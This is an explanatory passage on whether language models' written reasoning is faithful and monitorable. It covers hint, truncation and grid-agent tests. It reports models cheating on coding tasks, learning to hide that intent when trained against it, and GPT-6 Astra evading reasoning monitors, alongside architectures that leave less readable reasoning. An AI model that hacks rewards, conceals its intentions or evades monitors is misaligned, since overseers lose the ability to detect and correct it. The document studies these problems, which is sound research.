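Haiku's mistakes were visible because its reasoning contradicted its decision. Even reasoning that fits a decision may leave out what produced that decision. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. They have tested its faithfulness mainly by changing something and checking whether the answer changes.

In a hidden-hint test, researchers add a cue to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Suppose a language model has to say where the visitor is going, and the prompt mentions that a colleague thinks it is the car park. Over 100 runs, "car park" answers rise from 20 to 60, but only 10 of the explanations mention the colleague. At least 30 of the 40 extra answers therefore came with reasoning that omitted the cue responsible for them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires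 computation* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this kind. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. By 2025, researchers had found the same in models trained to reason at length, and had also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted cue.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off halfway, or by inserting an error such as changing "18 metres" to "8 metres", and then asking for the answer. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the answer often stayed the same. This suggests that the answer didn't depend on the altered text, but there are harmless explanations. The model may have corrected for the mistake, or the question may have been easy enough to answer without written steps.

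That last possibility led Emmons and colleagues, in 2025, to distinguish reasoning that accompanies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it. They gave Gemini models two kinds of hints. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them. They rarely followed hints that took several steps to decode, and when they did, they often wrote out the decoding. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* repeated the comparison on eleven models and reports that the effect holds. A written chain of thought is therefore more trustworthy on problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and a test on easy questions may be a poor guide to how trustworthy it is on hard ones.

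### Reasoning that moves the decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tests in a setting where the right answer is always known. The language model gpt-oss-20b steers an agent around a 9-by-9 grid, where it has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model is given the whole map, writes out its reasoning and chooses one of four directions.

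Probes, the small decoders used on the Sokoban network, could read the state of the game from the model's internal numbers. Before the model reasoned, they were always correct about whether it had the key and whether the door was open. After it reasoned, their accuracy fell to about 89%. They placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

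The researchers also asked whether the chosen move made sense given the decoded information. They fitted a value to each square from the model's own choices and defined the *belief-action gap* as:

R = (best expected value of any move) − (expected value of the move taken)

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is on square X and a 20% chance that it is on square Y. Moving left leads to a value of 5 from X and 0 from Y, so its expected value is 4. Moving up leads to a value of 1 from X and 3 from Y, so its expected value is 1.4. If the agent moves up, the gap is 4 − 1.4 = 2.6.

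Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Reasoning apparently brought the moves more into line with the decoded information, even though that information had become less precise. This evidence is weak because the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get 25%, and 45.2% afterwards. Some of the change in the gap may therefore reflect a better fit. Three of the failures are clearer cases, since the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

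The truncation test gave more solid results. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately. The chosen direction changed six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through the text. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the text included a stated choice, the direction had settled before that statement, typically more than 500 words or word fragments earlier. A sentence such as "so I should go left" therefore usually came after the point where the model would have made the same choice if stopped.

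The text before that point did affect the model's choice. The researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move on that map. Adding one sentence stating that the model's second most probable move was correct changed its choice every time the most probable move had a probability below 0.7. When that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence still changed the choice in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence did so in 9.6%.

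Inserted decisions barely changed the driving models' paths, but those models could rely on the car's recent movements, whereas the grid agent probably had to work out its move in the text. Influence is only part of faithfulness, though, because reasoning can cause a move without justifying it. A model that follows reasoning written about a different position, or an assertion with no argument, is not checking whether the text fits the map.

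Editing the model's internal numbers worked much less well. Adding a pattern associated with a particular direction produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing the model's entire internal state over the last 12 words or word fragments with the state from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases. In Sokoban, similar edits usually redirected the agent. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might succeed, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores the information. For now, editing the written reasoning gives more control over this agent than editing the internal signals researchers have found.

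### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Even an incomplete chain of thought can help reveal misbehavior. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second language model read the reasoning of models that were cheating on programming tasks. It often caught the cheating because the reasoning included phrases like "Let's hack". Training the models not to write such thoughts did not stop most of the cheating, and it taught them to hide their intentions.

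The property that matters here is *monitorability*, which is whether an observer can detect misbehaviour from the text. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. For example, an agent that writes "I'll delete the failing test" has revealed its misbehaviour even if it omits the reason. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each property needs its own evidence.

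In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was considerably harder to monitor than earlier ones. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and rates Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, but most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed it to do so. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

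Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra could not yet consistently conceal its methods on harder problems. This fits the distinction between necessary and accompanying reasoning. It also suggests that this protection will shrink as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study found this trend between GPT-5 and Astra and attributed it partly to the models' design, their training and the cost of long reasoning. In November, OpenAI reported that the next version was even better at evading monitoring in some tests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

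Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a word. The Sokoban network did something similar before each move. Astra's use of this design drew particular criticism, though several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no readable reasoning was left. Researchers would then have to find a model's plans inside the network, as they did with Sokoban, but without a game board to guide the search.

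### What an enforced plan explains

Enforcement avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on the model reporting its plan accurately. Suppose an ordinary program reads the delivery robot's plan and gives the robot one step at a time. The robot has parcels for the lecture hall and the cafeteria, and the plan puts the lecture hall first. If an engineer swaps the two steps, the robot goes to the cafeteria first. The explanation "It went to the lecture hall first because the plan put that step first" is therefore true of the system, and anyone can confirm it by making the swap. This makes the written plan a plan representation, at least for the order of steps.

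The language model still determines how each step is carried out, and its reasons may not appear in the plan. A robot sent to the lecture hall, for example, could take either staircase. The agent may also never finish the plan. In one set of runs on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed two. It completed the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, yet this was DeepSeek's most successful mode, solving 44.2% of them. In nearly all the tasks it solved, then, the agent did not repair the software by carrying out its full plan.

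Enforcing the plan also does not show why the model wrote it. With a planner, an engineer could lengthen the corridor to the lecture hall and see whether the cafeteria moves to first place. A language model might give the lecture hall's earlier closing time as its reason. To test that, the engineer would have to change the closing time in the prompt and request enough new plans to rule out chance, since the model may write different plans even when the prompt stays the same.

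There is little evidence that models choose planning modes well. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's declared planning modes among the tasks, keeping the number of uses of each mode the same. The expected success rate hardly changed, and no model did reliably better with its own choices than with the shuffled ones. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the task when choosing. But if a model declared that a task called for search because the object could be in several places, these results would give no reason to think that such judgements had helped. On ALFWorld, a judging model's ratings of the plans were also only weakly correlated with success, at 0.18 at most.

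A designer can make the choice of plan explicable by using the language model only to translate the request into goals, actions and costs, as in the system of Ying and colleagues, and having a planner choose the plan. The engineer can then trace the order of deliveries to the corridor lengths and closing times in the written description. If the language model has written down the wrong closing time, a plan that is justified by the description can still send the robot to a locked door, but someone can find the error in the description and correct it.
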